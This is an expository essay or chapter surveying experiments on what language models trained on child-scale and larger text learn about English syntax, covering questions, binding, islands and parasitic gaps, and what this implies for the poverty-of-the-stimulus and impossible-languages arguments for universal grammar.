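With 10 million words, the transformer scored above chance on all four constructions. Yang and colleagues take this as a sign that transformers can work out hierarchical regularities from indirect evidence alone. More text helped with islands, binding and "wanna", but not with questions, where the score at 100 million words was indistinguishable from chance.

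Restoring the direct evidence made no consistent difference. With it, transformers trained on 10 million words scored 55.0% on questions, and those trained on 50 million scored 54.1%. The smallest collection would have contained about 3,000 such questions (0.22% of 1.4 million sentences), although the filter was deliberately broad and some of them would not have been deciding questions. The estimates from Nina's and Adam's transcripts imply that a child hears no more than about 510 deciding questions by age three. A shortage of these questions was therefore not the main obstacle for these networks.

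The kind of text mattered more. Yang and colleagues report higher scores for learning questions from Wikipedia than from child-like text at all four sizes, though they write that the child-like text was better. With 100 million words, transformers trained on Wikipedia scored 60.4%, against 51.9% for those trained on the child-like text. Wikipedia's longer sentences may be the reason.

The same kind of network can do much better with more text. The original GPT-2, trained on 40 gigabytes of text (several billion words), scored 78.7% on questions. GPT-5.4, a much newer model, was asked which sentence was grammatical and scored at least 96.8% in each of the three question subcategories and at least 91.6% in each of the other six. These results count against the strong claim that no amount of text would be enough, but they don't refute the weak claim about child-scale input.

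Children seem to learn these constructions faster. Yang and colleagues cite studies in which children aged about three to four and a half formed questions correctly 38% of the time, while older children, up to nearly six, did so 80% of the time. On binding, children's accuracy rose from 57.5% at about four to 89.4% at six. These percentages are not directly comparable with the models' scores, because the children had to produce sentences or act them out, while the models only had to choose between two sentences. Even so, the models did poorly on questions, and training on ten times as much text did not improve their results.

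### Above chance is not enough

A 5-gram model has no access to phrase structure. Yet when trained on 10 million words, it scored higher than the transformer on questions (60.7% against 55.7%) and almost the same on "wanna". A score somewhat above 50% therefore does not show that a network has learned a rule about phrases.

The two sentences in a pair contain different word sequences, and these can be enough to identify the grammatical one. In the question pair above, only the ungrammatical sentence contains "the book will leave", and only the grammatical one contains "who did read". If one of these sequences is rare in the training text, a counting model may choose correctly without identifying which auxiliary belongs to the main clause.

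"Wanna" is an even clearer case. The sentences in each pair differ only in their first word, which is "who" or "what" in the ungrammatical sentence and "when", "how", "why" or "where" in the grammatical one. A model could do well just by finding the second group more probable at the start of such a sentence. When Yang and colleagues restored the direct evidence for questions and binding to the 50-million-word collection, the 5-gram model's score on "wanna" fell from 74.6% to 5.8%. The restored sentences were not examples of the "wanna" rule, so the drop must have come from changes in how often certain words and sequences occurred. The transformer's 92.1% at 100 million words is well above the 5-gram model's 73.6% and may reflect more than a preference for certain first words, but the test cannot show whether it does.

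The transformer's advantage over the 5-gram model is largest for binding. When trained on 50 million words, the transformer scored 65.1% and the 5-gram model 43.1%. But a transformer can also learn word-order rules that a 5-gram model cannot, such as "match 'himself' or 'herself' to the nearest noun". The two binding subcategories can be used to check whether it did.

In the first, most naturally represented by "The boy said the girl likes herself", the nearest noun always gives the right answer when the model has to choose between "himself" and "herself". The second has two types of sentence:

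- "The boy said that John's sister likes herself." The nearest noun is "sister", which gives the right answer.
- "The woman said that the man who saw the girl likes himself." The nearest noun is "girl", which gives the wrong answer.

If both types are equally common, a model that always matched the nearest noun would score 50% on the second subcategory. The transformer scored 79.9% on the first subcategory and 50.3% on the second after training on 50 million words, and 91.1% and 55.1% after training on 100 million. Most of the improvement in binding could therefore come from a word-order rule, which is the kind children are supposed to avoid.

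The transformer's best evidence comes from islands, though its scores vary widely by type. Trained on 50 million words with no direct evidence, it scored 91.3% on phrases like "after seeing Jack" and 83.7% on clauses introduced by words like "whether". The 5-gram model, which counts word sequences, scored about nine points lower on each, at 82.0% and 75.0%. On relative clauses, as in "*What did Ruth who helped like the girl?", the transformer scored only 41.6%, worse than guessing.

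### Adding biases to the network

If a transformer lacks a bias that children have, building one in should help it learn from the same text. Yang and colleagues tried three, using the 10-million-word collection without direct evidence:

- **Nested brackets.** The network first trained for 2,000 steps on strings of matching brackets, to give it a mild expectation that things nest.
- **Tree-guided attention.** An automatic parser supplied the grammatical structure of each sentence, and training pushed the network's attention toward words that were close together in that structure.
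- **Fading recency.** The network began by concentrating on nearby words and gradually took in more distant ones, on the theory that young children's limited memory helps them learn.

The fading bias subtracts 0.6ᵗ × d from an earlier word's attention score, where t is the number of the current pass through the text and d is the word's distance. For a word five positions back, the penalty is 3 when t is 1, which cuts the word's weight relative to the current word to about a twentieth of what it would otherwise be. When t is 10, the penalty is 0.03 and has almost no effect.

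On BLiMP and two other general grammar tests, tree-guided attention helped most, followed by fading recency. On PoSH-Bench, the differences were smaller and less consistent. Tree-guided attention improved scores on binding and questions, and brackets combined with fading recency improved scores on islands. None of the biases closed the gap with children on every construction.

This result is a problem for a simple version of nativism. The tree-guided network received the structure of every training sentence, which is more grammatical help than universal grammar is supposed to give a child, and it still did not reliably learn the constructions. McCoy and colleagues' tree-based networks, by contrast, scored nearly perfectly on artificial English. But Yang and colleagues tested only one version of each bias, with one network size and 10 million words. A different way of building in phrase structure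 might work better, and a child could have several biases that work only in combination.

### The argument from data efficiency

Jeffrey Bowers, a psychologist at the University of Bristol, draws a nativist conclusion from the difference in learning speed. In *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*, Bowers and Mitchell point out that universal grammar was meant to explain two things: why languages are alike and why children learn them so quickly. Their argument that models learn slowly because they lack children's biases has four steps:

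1. Children learn a language from tens of millions of words.
2. Language models need far more.
3. So children have helpful biases that the models lack.
4. Those biases are specific to language.

The usual evidence for the second step is the amount of text used to train frontier models, but this exaggerates the gap in grammar. Those trillions of words also teach a model facts, programming and dozens of languages, and English syntax alone does not require so many. Bazin and colleagues find that models learn much of ordinary grammar within the first 10 million words, and ten times as much text raised GPT-BERT's BLiMP score by only five points. The gap is much more serious for rare constructions. GPT-2 needed several billion words to reach 78.7% on questions, at least a hundred times what a child hears by age five.

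The third step is probably true, although part of the difference could come from what children see and hear besides words. Giving models images and feedback has not helped them much so far, but the attempts have been crude.

The fourth step is the weakest. A child might learn faster because of better memory, a better sense of what other people mean, or a more efficient general way of learning. General changes can make a large difference to networks too. GPT-BERT did better on BLiMP with 10 million words than a standard GPT-2 did with 100 million, and its main innovation, filling in hidden words as well as predicting the next one, is not specific to language. The comparison was not controlled, because GPT-BERT also used different training text and had no limit on repetition. Still, it shows that one cannot infer a missing language faculty from the number of words a particular network needs.

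Bowers and Mitchell also cite an attempt by McCoy and Griffiths (2025) to give networks human-like biases about language before training them on text. According to Bowers, this did not make the networks learn much more efficiently. That makes it less likely that a quick fix will let models learn as fast as children, but it is also a problem for nativists. If adding these biases barely helps, the lack of them may not be why the models learn slowly. Nativists can reply that these were the wrong biases, but then they need to say which ones are right and show that a network with them learns faster.

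Bazin and colleagues conclude that models trained on child-scale input have neither refuted the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument nor shown that universal grammar is necessary.

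## What children know about grammar that models get wrong

The argument from the models' success needs a third premise, that a model ends up with the same knowledge of grammar as a child. Researchers have been testing this since 2018 on sentences like "I know what the lion devoured", in which "what" is the object of "devoured" but comes before it. English speakers agree on many restrictions on such sentences, although few speakers were ever taught them.

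### Fillers, gaps and surprise

In "I know what the lion devoured yesterday", "what" stands for the thing devoured. Linguists call "what" the filler, the empty position after "devoured" the gap, and the link between them a filler-gap dependency. A filler needs a gap and a gap needs a filler, so only two of these four sentences are grammatical:

| | Gap after "devoured" | No gap |
|---|---|---|
| **Filler** | I know what the lion devoured yesterday. | *I know what the lion devoured the gazelle yesterday. |
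| **No filler** | *I know that the lion devoured yesterday. | I know that the lion devoured the gazelle yesterday. |

Wilcox, Futrell and Levy, in *Using Computational Models to Test Syntactic Learnability* (2022), used sets of four like this to test language models. They measured surprisal, which is −log₂ of the probability that a model gives a word in its context. When "yesterday" comes right after "devoured", it shows that the object is missing. If its probability there is 1/8 in the sentence with "what" and 1/128 in the one with "that", its surprisal is 3 bits in the first and 7 bits in the second, and the filler "what" has made it 16 times more probable.

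This comparison shows how strongly the model expects a gap, which the model never reports directly. Suppose that the probability of a gap after "devoured" is 0.5 if the sentence has "what" and 0.01 if it has "that". Suppose also that "yesterday" follows a gap 2% of the time in either case and cannot occur there without one. The probabilities of "yesterday" are then:

- With "what": 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.01
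- With "that": 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002

The ratio is 50, the same as the ratio between the probabilities of a gap. How common the word "yesterday" is makes no difference.

The test also applies to islands, which are phrases that a question word cannot move out of. Inside an island, a filler earlier in the sentence should not make a gap more likely, so the difference in surprisal between "what" and "that" should shrink to about zero.

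### Evidence that networks learn islands

Wilcox and colleagues tested two LSTMs, GPT-2, GPT-3 and a 5-gram model. All four neural networks learned that fillers are linked to gaps, but the 5-gram model did not. The networks were not just copying frequencies. In *Wall Street Journal* text, gaps are about twice as common in subject position as in object position, but three of the four networks predicted them most strongly in object position. The networks also linked fillers to gaps across up to five nested clauses, though only nine of about 100,000 CHILDES sentences had even four layers of nesting.

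The researchers then tested seven kinds of island. One is a clause that begins with a word like "after", as in "*I know what the patron got mad after the librarian misplaced." In 28 of 32 tests, the filler had a significantly smaller effect inside the island than in a matching sentence without one. Under a stricter standard, which required no detectable effect inside the island, the networks passed 42 of 64 tests. They did worst when the island was a subject. The smaller LSTM, trained on 90 million tokens of Wikipedia, did about as well as GPT-3, which was trained on more than a thousand times as much text.

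Wilcox and colleagues tested whether a complicated phrase blocks every kind of information or only the link between a filler and a gap. In sentences such as "The actress got mad after they insulted her performance", the networks still gave "her" a higher probability than "his" inside the island, so they had learned something specific to fillers and gaps.

Wilcox and colleagues conclude that their results refute the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument for these structures. But a smaller effect doesn't show that the models have learned a ban, and with a few dozen sentences per test, noise can make an effect indistinguishable from zero. In 2020, the linguist Rui Chaves argued that the LSTMs in earlier experiments in this series had more likely picked up surface regularities than abstract rules.

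Results also depend on the choice of test. In PoSH-Bench, transformers scored above 80% on islands like "after seeing Jack" and on clauses introduced by words like "whether". But Yang and colleagues cite Chang and colleagues (2025), who used stricter scoring and found that models trained on 10 to 100 million words had learned neither.

### Two gaps for one question word

Some gaps inside islands are acceptable. "I know what the spy burned after reading last night" has a gap after "burned" and another after "reading". The second gap is inside an island, but the first makes it acceptable. Linguists call the second gap a parasitic gap. Similarly, a question word cannot leave a gap in only one of two phrases joined by "and", but it can leave one in both, which linguists call across-the-board movement.

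Lan, Chemla and Katzir, in *Large Language Models and the Argument from the Poverty of the Stimulus*, tested whether models know these patterns:

| Pattern | Grammatical | Ungrammatical |
|---|---|---|
| Parasitic gap | I know who John's talking to is going to annoy soon. | *I know who John's talking to is going to annoy you soon. |
| Across-the-board movement | I know who John met recently and is going to annoy soon. | *I know who John met recently and is going to annoy you soon. |

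The first sentence is hard to read, but it means that John will annoy someone by talking to them. In both patterns, the second gap is open when "soon" directly follows "annoy" and filled when "you" comes between the two words.

The researchers tested seven models. They converted the amount of training text into years of a child's experience by assuming 11 million words a year, which is more than the 2 to 7 million in other estimates.

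| Models | Training tokens | Equivalent experience |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM and transformer trained on CHILDES | 8.6 million | 10 months |
| LSTM and transformer trained on Wikipedia | 90 million | 8 years |
| GPT-2 | 8 billion | 730 years |
| GPT-3 | 114 billion | 10,300 years |
| GPT-J | 402 billion | 36,540 years |

The test used 8,064 sets of sentences for parasitic gaps and 6,624 for across-the-board movement. A model passed if it gave the grammatical continuation a higher probability than the ungrammatical one by any margin. GPT-3 did best, with 40.9% on parasitic gaps and 71.6% on across-the-board movement. None of the other six models scored above 18.1% on parasitic gaps or 30.1% on across-the-board movement. Guessing would give 50%, so most of the models systematically gave the ungrammatical continuation a higher probability.

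The reason might be that "annoy you" is a much more common sequence than "annoy soon". Lan and colleagues therefore added a more lenient test, which measures whether a filler at least shifts the model's predictions toward the correct word. Suppose that, with "who" earlier in the sentence, the surprisal of "you" is 4 bits and that of "soon" is 7, so the wrong word is 3 bits less surprising. The model still passes if "you" is 7 bits less surprising than "soon" in the matching sentence without a filler, because the filler has narrowed the gap. Even on this test, only GPT-3 and GPT-J did convincingly well, and GPT-2 stayed below 80%.

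### Adding the missing examples

These failures could come from the networks or from their training text. To find out which, Lan and colleagues added 200 sentences to the Wikipedia text and retrained the transformer. The added sentences, such as "I know who John's friendship with will annoy soon", were simpler than the test sentences.

| Pattern | Test | Original text (%) | With added examples (%) |
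|---|---|---|---|
| Parasitic gaps | Prefers the grammatical sentence | 1.3 | 5.3 |
| Parasitic gaps | Filler moves it in the right direction | 14.4 | 65.5 |
| Across-the-board movement | Prefers the grammatical sentence | 13.7 | 35.8 |
| Across-the-board movement | Filler moves it in the right direction | 56.7 | 97.2 |

Lan and colleagues take this as tentative evidence that the original text was too poor, but the evidence is weaker than the jump to 97.2% suggests. It comes from a single training run, and the retrained network still preferred the ungrammatical sentence in about 95% of the parasitic-gap pairs. Lan and colleagues also acknowledge that a model could pass the lenient test just by associating "who" with a later "soon". Several of the added sentences contain that combination, so this shortcut may explain some of the improvement.

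Later models do much better. Johnsen (2025) asked models including GPT-4 and Llama 3 to rate the acceptability of sentences and found that they reliably separated good parasitic gaps from bad ones. A transformer trained on enough text, and then trained further to follow instructions, can evidently acquire knowledge that GPT-2 lacked.

### Norwegian islands

Languages differ in what counts as an island. English does not allow "*That was the book that I wondered whether he had read", but the equivalent sentence is fine in Norwegian. Both languages forbid "*What did the letter about create problems?" A child must therefore learn some restrictions from experience, which is consistent with the theory of innate principles and adjustable parameters.

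*Learning filler-gap dependencies with neural language models* (Kobzeva, Arehalli and colleagues, 2025) compared LSTMs and GPT-2-style transformers trained on 90 million tokens of English Wikipedia and 113 million of Norwegian. The models captured some of the differences between the languages, but they sometimes learned a narrower rule than people do, and they treated some island violations as possible in English.

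Accepting ungrammatical sentences is a harder mistake to correct than rejecting grammatical ones, because the learner has to draw conclusions from what it never hears. Kobzeva and colleagues conclude that current evidence does not show that a learner can acquire these rules without domain-specific biases. This is a weaker claim than saying the biases are necessary.

### One rule or several

Other phrases besides question words can be fillers. In "The author, the teacher liked", the speaker has moved the object to the front to make it the topic, which linguists call topicalization. "It was the author that the teacher liked" has a similar link between "the author" and the object position after "liked". Many linguists think that one mechanism underlies all these constructions, partly because the same islands restrict them. *Generalizations across filler-gap dependencies in neural language models*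 (Howitt et al., 2024) explains that a learner with one general rule can apply what it learns from questions to rarer constructions, while a learner that handles each construction separately needs enough examples of every one.

Howitt and colleagues gave LSTMs extra examples of one construction and found no improvement on the others. Larger models, however, look different internally. *Filling in the Mechanisms* (Desai and Nair, 2026) describes a way to test whether a model processes two constructions with some of the same mechanisms. After "Who did the teacher like", a model should predict a question mark, and after "Did the teacher like", it should predict an object such as "him". Researchers search the network's internal vectors for a component that carries this difference. They then copy it from the first sentence into the second and see whether the prediction changes from "him" to a question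 mark. If a component found in questions has the same effect on topicalized sentences, the model processes the two constructions partly in the same way.

Boguraev and colleagues (2025) used this method on a model with 6.9 billion weights and found mechanisms shared by seven constructions. Desai and Nair applied it to a GPT-2-sized network trained on a 100-million-word BabyLM collection. They also found signs of a shared mechanism, but its effect varied with the words and constructions, and it was far less general than the one linguists propose.

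### The order in which children and models learn

Two commentaries on Futrell and Mahowald's article, one by Howitt and Lidz and the other by McDermott-Hinman and Feiman, point out that models and children differ in the course of their learning. Futrell and Mahowald reply that even so, a system that succeeds shows something about how language learning is possible. This is true, but a model that learns in a different order is weaker evidence about how children learn, because two learners can reach similar knowledge by different routes.

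One difference is how early children show grammatical knowledge. Desai and Nair cite experiments in which children were sensitive to filler-gap dependencies at 18 months. At 2 to 7 million words a year, a child of that age has heard about 3 to 10 million words. Desai and Nair conclude that language models need far more words than children do to generalize comparably. Children also respect some islands by the age of three, according to studies that Yang and colleagues cite.

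Frequency also seems to affect children and models differently. Ozaki and colleagues (2022) found that LSTMs' success in learning a filler-gap construction depended closely on how common it was. Topicalization is almost absent from English speech to children, yet a study of several languages found signs of it in children's speech at around age two. This comparison is only suggestive, because topicalization is much more common in some languages than in English.

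Children and models also make different errors. In the experiments on artificial English, transformers followed the word-order rule for a long time before many switched to the phrase-based one. Children aged three and older mostly avoid the mistakes that the word-order rule predicts. Younger children may follow that rule too, but experimenters cannot observe this, because a toddler who barely combines words cannot produce a question with a clause inside its subject.

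### Probability and grammaticality

Ziv and colleagues also object that a model may not represent grammatical correctness separately from probability, a point they take from the linguists Danny Fox and Roni Katzir. Katzir also raised it against Piantadosi. For example, Lan and colleagues note that "John would like to eat a freshly made splat" is very unlikely but perfectly grammatical. A low probability could mean that a sentence breaks a rule or only that its content is odd.

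Minimal pairs avoid much of this problem because the two sentences have nearly the same content. Lan and colleagues also rely on this, since otherwise their tests would show nothing about what can be learned from the training text. They test only cases where the grammatical continuation should also be the more probable one.

This reply justifies the experiments, but it answers only part of the objection. A model can prefer the right sentence in every minimal pair without distinguishing internally between "wrong" and "unlikely". Such a model lacks some of the knowledge that a speaker has.

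### Asking for judgments

The obvious way to test whether a model can tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones is to ask it to judge them, as linguists ask speakers. Dentella and colleagues (2023) did this with three models from the GPT-3 generation. The models tended to call a sentence grammatical whether or not it was, and their answers changed when the researchers repeated the question. Dentella and colleagues concluded that the models did not reliably make the distinction.

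Hu and colleagues (2024) reused the same materials but compared the probabilities that the models assigned to matched sentences. The models were highly accurate by this measure, and their probabilities also reflected finer differences in people's judgments. The two results are compatible because a model can use a rule when predicting words and still answer questions about it badly, much as a fluent speaker may be unable to explain a point of grammar. Using the rule is what matters for the argument about innateness, because young children cannot answer such questions either.

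Murphy and colleagues (2025) argued that newer models still fail to capture basic principles of linguistic structure. In one prompt, they introduced an invented word, "glart", which can refer to a group of aliens or to the act of pleasing, and asked whether "Glarts glarts glart glarts glarts" is grammatical. The psychologist Gary Lupyan criticized these experiments and maintains that large language models "have learned to use language".

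Futrell and Mahowald side with Lupyan. Although they are professional linguists, they were unsure how to answer the question about glarts, because it does not specify whether the verb takes an object or which of the two parties is its subject. They put it to Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in early 2026. The model gave the answer that Murphy and colleagues had intended and added that the answer could change if the verb worked differently from English "please". A model that can give this answer is not limited to saying yes, though Futrell and Mahowald admit that they picked an especially fanciful prompt and do not recommend judging models by single prompts.

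The more systematic evidence also shows that current frontier models come close to satisfying the premise about knowledge, at least for the constructions linguists usually cite. GPT-5.4 scored above 90% in every subcategory of PoSH-Bench when asked which of two sentences was grammatical, and Johnsen's results extend to parasitic gaps. Futrell and Mahowald think the models' internal analyses of sentences can still be wrong and do not always generalize the way people's do.

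### What a success or a failure can show

Frontier models may have learned this from data that no child has. Their training data probably include linguistics articles that discuss parasitic gaps and mark the ungrammatical examples with asterisks. If a model's correct judgments draw on those articles, they are even weaker evidence about children.

When a small model trained on 90 million tokens fails on parasitic gaps, the cause may be its size or training method rather than a lack of evidence in the text. Lan and colleagues argue that a bias against these patterns is unlikely, because engineers have spent decades improving the models' handling of language. That strengthens the case that the text has too little evidence, but an architecture with no bias against a pattern can still learn it slowly.

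A more decisive experiment would train the same network twice on about as much text as a child hears, once with added examples of parasitic gaps and once without. If the network fully learned parasitic gaps with the added examples but failed without them, its size and training method could not explain the failure. The Wikipedia transformer did not learn them even with the extra examples. After retraining, it still almost always preferred the ungrammatical sentence.

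Even that experiment would not show what the child's advantage is. Lan and colleagues set aside whether the knowledge in question is specific to language or shared with other kinds of thinking.

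## The argument from impossible languages and the evidence from people

Critics who say language models learn too little grammar also object that the models "learn too well", as Quanta Magazine puts it. In *The False Promise of ChatGPT*, a *New York Times* essay, Chomsky, Roberts and Watumull (2023) wrote that such programs learn "humanly possible and humanly impossible languages with equal facility". They argued that humans can't do this because universal grammar limits the languages we can learn.

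In an interview a month later, *ChatGPT and human intelligence* (Chomsky and Mirfakhraie, 2023), Chomsky called the models' need for astronomical amounts of text a minor flaw and their success with impossible languages the major one. He compared the models to a physicist whose theory lists many things that happen and many that can't, without distinguishing them. Moro, Greco and Cappa (2023), in *Large languages, impossible languages and human brains*, likewise conclude that LLMs are unsuitable as models of the human language faculty, because no language is impossible for them in the way some are for us.

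### The steps of the argument

As an argument for an innate language faculty, it has five steps:

1. Humans cannot acquire certain languages as native languages.
2. Language models learn those languages as easily as real ones.
3. So humans have a constraint that the models lack.
4. That constraint is innate.
5. It is specific to language.

The first three steps would be enough to show that language models are not good models of human learners, which is Chomsky and Moro's main conclusion. The last two steps need separate support. For example, people could fail to learn some languages because they have a poor memory for exact positions, a limit that need not be specific to language. A transformer would not share this limit, because it receives the position of every token.

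When the argument first appeared, little evidence supported its second premise. Manova objected in *A reply to Moro et alia's claim* that neither the article by Moro and colleagues nor a 2024 letter in *Nature* by Bolhuis and colleagues named a model that had produced an impossible language. The *New York Times* essay did link to an experiment by Jeff Mitchell and Jeffrey Bowers (2020), but that experiment used recurrent networks, not the transformers that ChatGPT uses. Researchers have since tested transformers, with mixed results.

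Even if both premises are true, the argument does not answer Piantadosi's argument, which requires only one learner that acquires English from a child's input without a bias specific to language. It would not matter if that learner could also acquire languages that no child could. But its success would not explain why human languages are so alike.

### Impossible, implausible and unattested languages

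Researchers have used "impossible" for several kinds of invented language, and only one kind is relevant to the first premise:

| Kind of language | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unattested | No human community is known to have used it. | English with the meanings of "cat" and "dog" swapped |
| Implausible | It goes against a tendency among the world's languages. | A language with the verb before the object but "on" after its noun: "She put the book the table on" |
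| Impossible | No child could acquire it as a native language from ordinary exposure. | A language that makes a sentence negative by putting "no" after the third word: "Birds fly south no in winter" |

The first example is unattested, but a child would have no trouble learning it. An implausible language may exist, as Finnish does. It normally puts the verb before the object but mostly puts words like "on" after the noun. The third example is only a candidate for an impossible language, since nobody has shown that children could not learn it. Linguists consider it impossible because the position of "no" depends on counting words rather than on phrases.

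In *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025) define an impossible language more strictly, as one that violates innate, specifically linguistic biases. They want to exclude mere tendencies, which may have other causes. But calling a language impossible in this sense already assumes steps 4 and 5, which would make the argument circular. The definition in the table avoids this by leaving open why children could not learn the language.

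### Why absence proves little

No known language places its negative word by counting, and this is the usual reason for thinking such a rule is impossible. The strength of this evidence depends on how often the rule would arise if nothing prevented it. Suppose linguists have good descriptions of 200 languages with independent histories. If the rule would arise in 1% of languages, the probability that none of the 200 has it is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. If it would arise in 5%, the probability is 0.95²⁰⁰, or about 1 in 28,500, and chance is a very poor explanation. But nobody knows how often counting rules would arise, and related languages are not independent, because they inherit features from a common ancestor.

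Kallini and Potts point out that migration and contact between peoples have also affected which languages survive for linguists to study. Linguists have been wrong before about which languages are possible. In the 1970s, they still debated whether any language put the object first. Smith, Tsimpli and Ouhalla (1993), in *Learning the impossible*, cite that debate as a warning that what seems impossible today may turn out to be common.

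A language may also not exist because it would be inconvenient to use. Ziv and colleagues imagine a version of English in which people say every sentence four times. A child could surely learn it, but speakers would soon stop repeating themselves. The third-word rule is less obviously inconvenient. In "The old man no who lives next door sleeps", four words separate "no" from "sleeps", the verb it negates. Speakers might gradually move "no" closer to the verb, even if every child could learn the original rule.

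The psychologist Elizabeth Bates illustrates the general point with eating. In every culture, most people eat with their hands, with or without a tool such as a fork. Bates (1997), in *On Language Savants and the Structure of the Mind*, explains this by the structure of the hand, the position of the mouth and the kinds of food we eat, without assuming an innate module for eating by hand. Languages might likewise resemble one another because there are few good ways to express complicated meanings in a stream of sound.

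This explanation works better for some patterns than for others. Counting to three is easy, and a rule that uses it is simple to write down, so the absence of such a rule from unrelated languages still needs an explanation. Experiments on people are needed to determine whether that explanation lies in the learner.

### Adults learning invented rules

Bolhuis and colleagues rest their case largely on brain scans. In the best-known experiment, Musso and colleagues (2003) taught German speakers rules of Italian or Japanese. Some were real, such as the Italian rule that lets speakers leave out the subject. The researchers invented the others to break the principles of universal grammar, while keeping the vocabulary of the real language. One invented rule put the negative word after the third word of the sentence. It turned "Paolo mangia la pera" ("Paolo eats the pear") into "Paolo mangia la no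 pera", although real Italian puts "non" before the verb. Another formed questions by reversing the order of all the words.

The participants judged whether sentences followed the rules while a scanner recorded their brain activity. As they learned the real rules, activity increased in Broca's area, a region in the left frontal lobe that is important for language. Activity there did not increase in this way as they learned the invented rules. The pattern was the same for Italian and Japanese.

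But Futrell and Mahowald point out that the participants learned the impossible version of Italian about as accurately, and about as fast, as the real one. Summaries sometimes get this wrong. For example, the Max Planck Institute for Human Cognitive and Brain Sciences' *Artificial grammar learning* describes the experiment as showing that people can learn a new language if it follows the principles of natural grammars but not if it violates them.

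Musso's results therefore support only the claim that adults process the two kinds of rule differently, which is weaker than the first premise. Defenders of the premise can say that the participants learned the real rules with their language faculty and solved the invented ones as puzzles. This is consistent with the interview, where Chomsky describes impossible languages as ones that humans cannot acquire "in the manner of children (if at all)". On this view, an infant cannot solve such puzzles and so would never learn an impossible language.

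That inference from adults to infants is uncertain. The participants had spoken German all their lives, and German grammar depends on phrases, as the grammar of real Italian and Japanese does. Decades of practice with such rules might make the brain treat a new phrase-based rule as language and a counting rule as something else. Kallini and Potts mention that artificial-language experiments in general cannot avoid the influence of the languages participants already speak. The scans could therefore reflect what the participants had learned rather than what they were born with.

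There is also evidence that the activity in Broca's area is not specific to language. Neuroscientists scanned 16 Italian speakers while they learned rules for arranging visual symbols. Some rules fixed the exact distance between two symbols, as a counting rule does with words, and others allowed the distance to vary. Part of Broca's area became active as people learned the flexible rules but not the rigid ones, as it had in an earlier experiment with language. Broca's area might have evolved for language and now serve other purposes too, but the scans do not show that, and they give little support to the fifth step.

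### Christopher and the invented language Epun

If adults learn impossible rules by general reasoning, someone with a gift for languages but poor general reasoning should find those rules much harder to learn. In 1993, Smith and colleagues described such a person, a 31-year-old man called Christopher. He could not look after himself and lived in an institution. His scores on tests of nonverbal intelligence ranged from 40 to 75, where the average is 100. But his verbal scores were close to normal, and he could read and translate about 16 languages.

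The researchers taught him Epun, a language they had invented, over about nine months. They gave him example sentences to work out the grammar from and then asked him to translate. Four first-year linguistics students did the same exercises for comparison. Epun began with ordinary rules and later introduced some that linguists thought impossible:

| Invented rule | Christopher | The four students |
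|---|---|---|
| To make a sentence negative, put the verb before the subject and add no word for "not". | Wrong in 5 of 8 sentences at first, then gradually better | No errors |
| In the past tense, put the object first. | Wrong in all 6 sentences with an object, then in all 7 past-tense sentences of a later exercise | Three of the four mastered it |
| For emphasis, attach "nog" to the third word of the clause. | Never worked it out | None worked it out |
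| With "she and I", use the verb ending for "they" (feminine). With "he and I", use the ending for singular "you". | Learned the first part, but used the masculine "they" ending for "he and I" | One learned both parts, and three used the ending for "we" |

The rule for emphasis is the important one, because it depends on counting. If English worked like Epun, "The man did go yesterday" would be "The man went-nog yesterday", but "Lodon did go yesterday" would be "Lodon went yesterday-nog". The marker goes on the third word, which is the verb in the first sentence and "yesterday" in the second. Christopher usually attached it to the verb or left it out. The students said they were baffled. They had tried to work out what kinds of word or phrase the marker attached to, and had not thought of counting.

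This is better behavioral evidence for the first premise than Musso's experiment, because all five learners missed a very simple rule. It suggests that people don't look for counting rules in a language, even if they could follow one. But there were only five learners, all adults who knew other languages. Four were studying linguistics, and Smith and colleagues suspect that people with less training might have been more willing to try counting.

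The result also did not fit the researchers' prediction that the students would use general intelligence to make up for an unhelpful language faculty, as they apparently did with the negative and the past tense. Because the students failed with "nog", the experiment cannot distinguish a rule that the language faculty rejects from one that is just hard to spot.

Christopher's trouble was not limited to impossible rules, since he also never mastered Epun's auxiliary verbs, which the researchers had modeled on English. Bates, who reviewed a later book about him, argues that general learning and habits carried over from other languages can explain all his results. She adds that any sophisticated learner has to recognize objects and how parts relate to wholes, and that grammatical phrases are an example of this. On that view, even a strong preference for rules about phrases would not have to be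 specific to language.

### Evidence from children

The first premise is about children, and a direct test would mean raising a child with nothing but an impossible language. Kallini and Potts call this "deeply unethical". Bolhuis and colleagues nevertheless state flatly that children are incapable of acquiring patterns based on linear order, citing a 1971 book by Chomsky. The familiar evidence is that children learning English mostly avoid the rule "front the first auxiliary". But English doesn't have that rule, so their behavior shows which rule they prefer when they hear English, but not what they would do if every adult around them consistently fronted the first auxiliary.

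Short experiments with harmless invented languages show that children can have stronger word-order preferences than adults. Culbertson and Newport (2015) taught children and adults small languages in which nouns appeared with an adjective or a number word. Real languages tend to put both on the same side of the noun, as English does in "red cars" and "two cars". Both groups favored this arrangement, but the children favored it much more strongly.

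That is a reason to be careful about using adults as stand-ins for infants. It also helps defenders of the premise, since children might also resist counting rules more than adults do. But the less favored orders in this experiment were only implausible, not impossible, and the participants' own language also puts both kinds of word on the same side. Ziv and colleagues, who defend the generative view, mention that researchers have attributed this tendency to domain-general learning.

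### What each result on models would mean

Experiments on people therefore leave the first premise plausible but unproven, which limits what any experiment on models can establish. The possible results would still have different consequences for the two sides:

| How models learn impossible languages | What defenders of an innate faculty can say | What critics can say |
|---|---|---|
| As easily as real ones | Humans have a constraint that the models lack, and it may explain why languages are alike. | The constraint could be a general one, such as limited memory, or the similarities could come from communication. |
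| Less easily than real ones | The invented languages may simply be more complicated. | A learner without a language faculty can share human preferences, so the similarities among languages do not require one. |
| Some as easily, others less easily | One success is enough to show that the models lack a human constraint. | The pattern shows which human preferences a general learner can reproduce. |

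Ziv and colleagues think that if models cannot tell possible languages from impossible ones, this may undermine them as models of human cognition, and that if they can, this is evidence against the idea that innate biases specific to language explain why languages are alike. The second inference holds only if the models themselves have no such biases, which is likely but not established for transformers.

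Bowers and Mitchell argue that a model's success with an impossible language falsifies the claim that it learns as humans do. They consider failure almost uninformative, because the no-free-lunch theorems imply that every model will do badly on some language. Failure is especially unsurprising when researchers have shuffled the words at random, because there is no structure left to learn.

They are right about random languages. But if a model had difficulty with a language as orderly and simple as English, that would be informative, because complexity could not explain the difficulty. A model's success in learning a language is also less decisive than they suggest, because it counts against the model only if people really could not learn that language.

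Futrell and Mahowald use Musso's experiment to argue that a model can be informative even if it also learns impossible languages. They say it isn't clear that humans learn only possible languages either, since adults who learned the invented Italian would fail that test.

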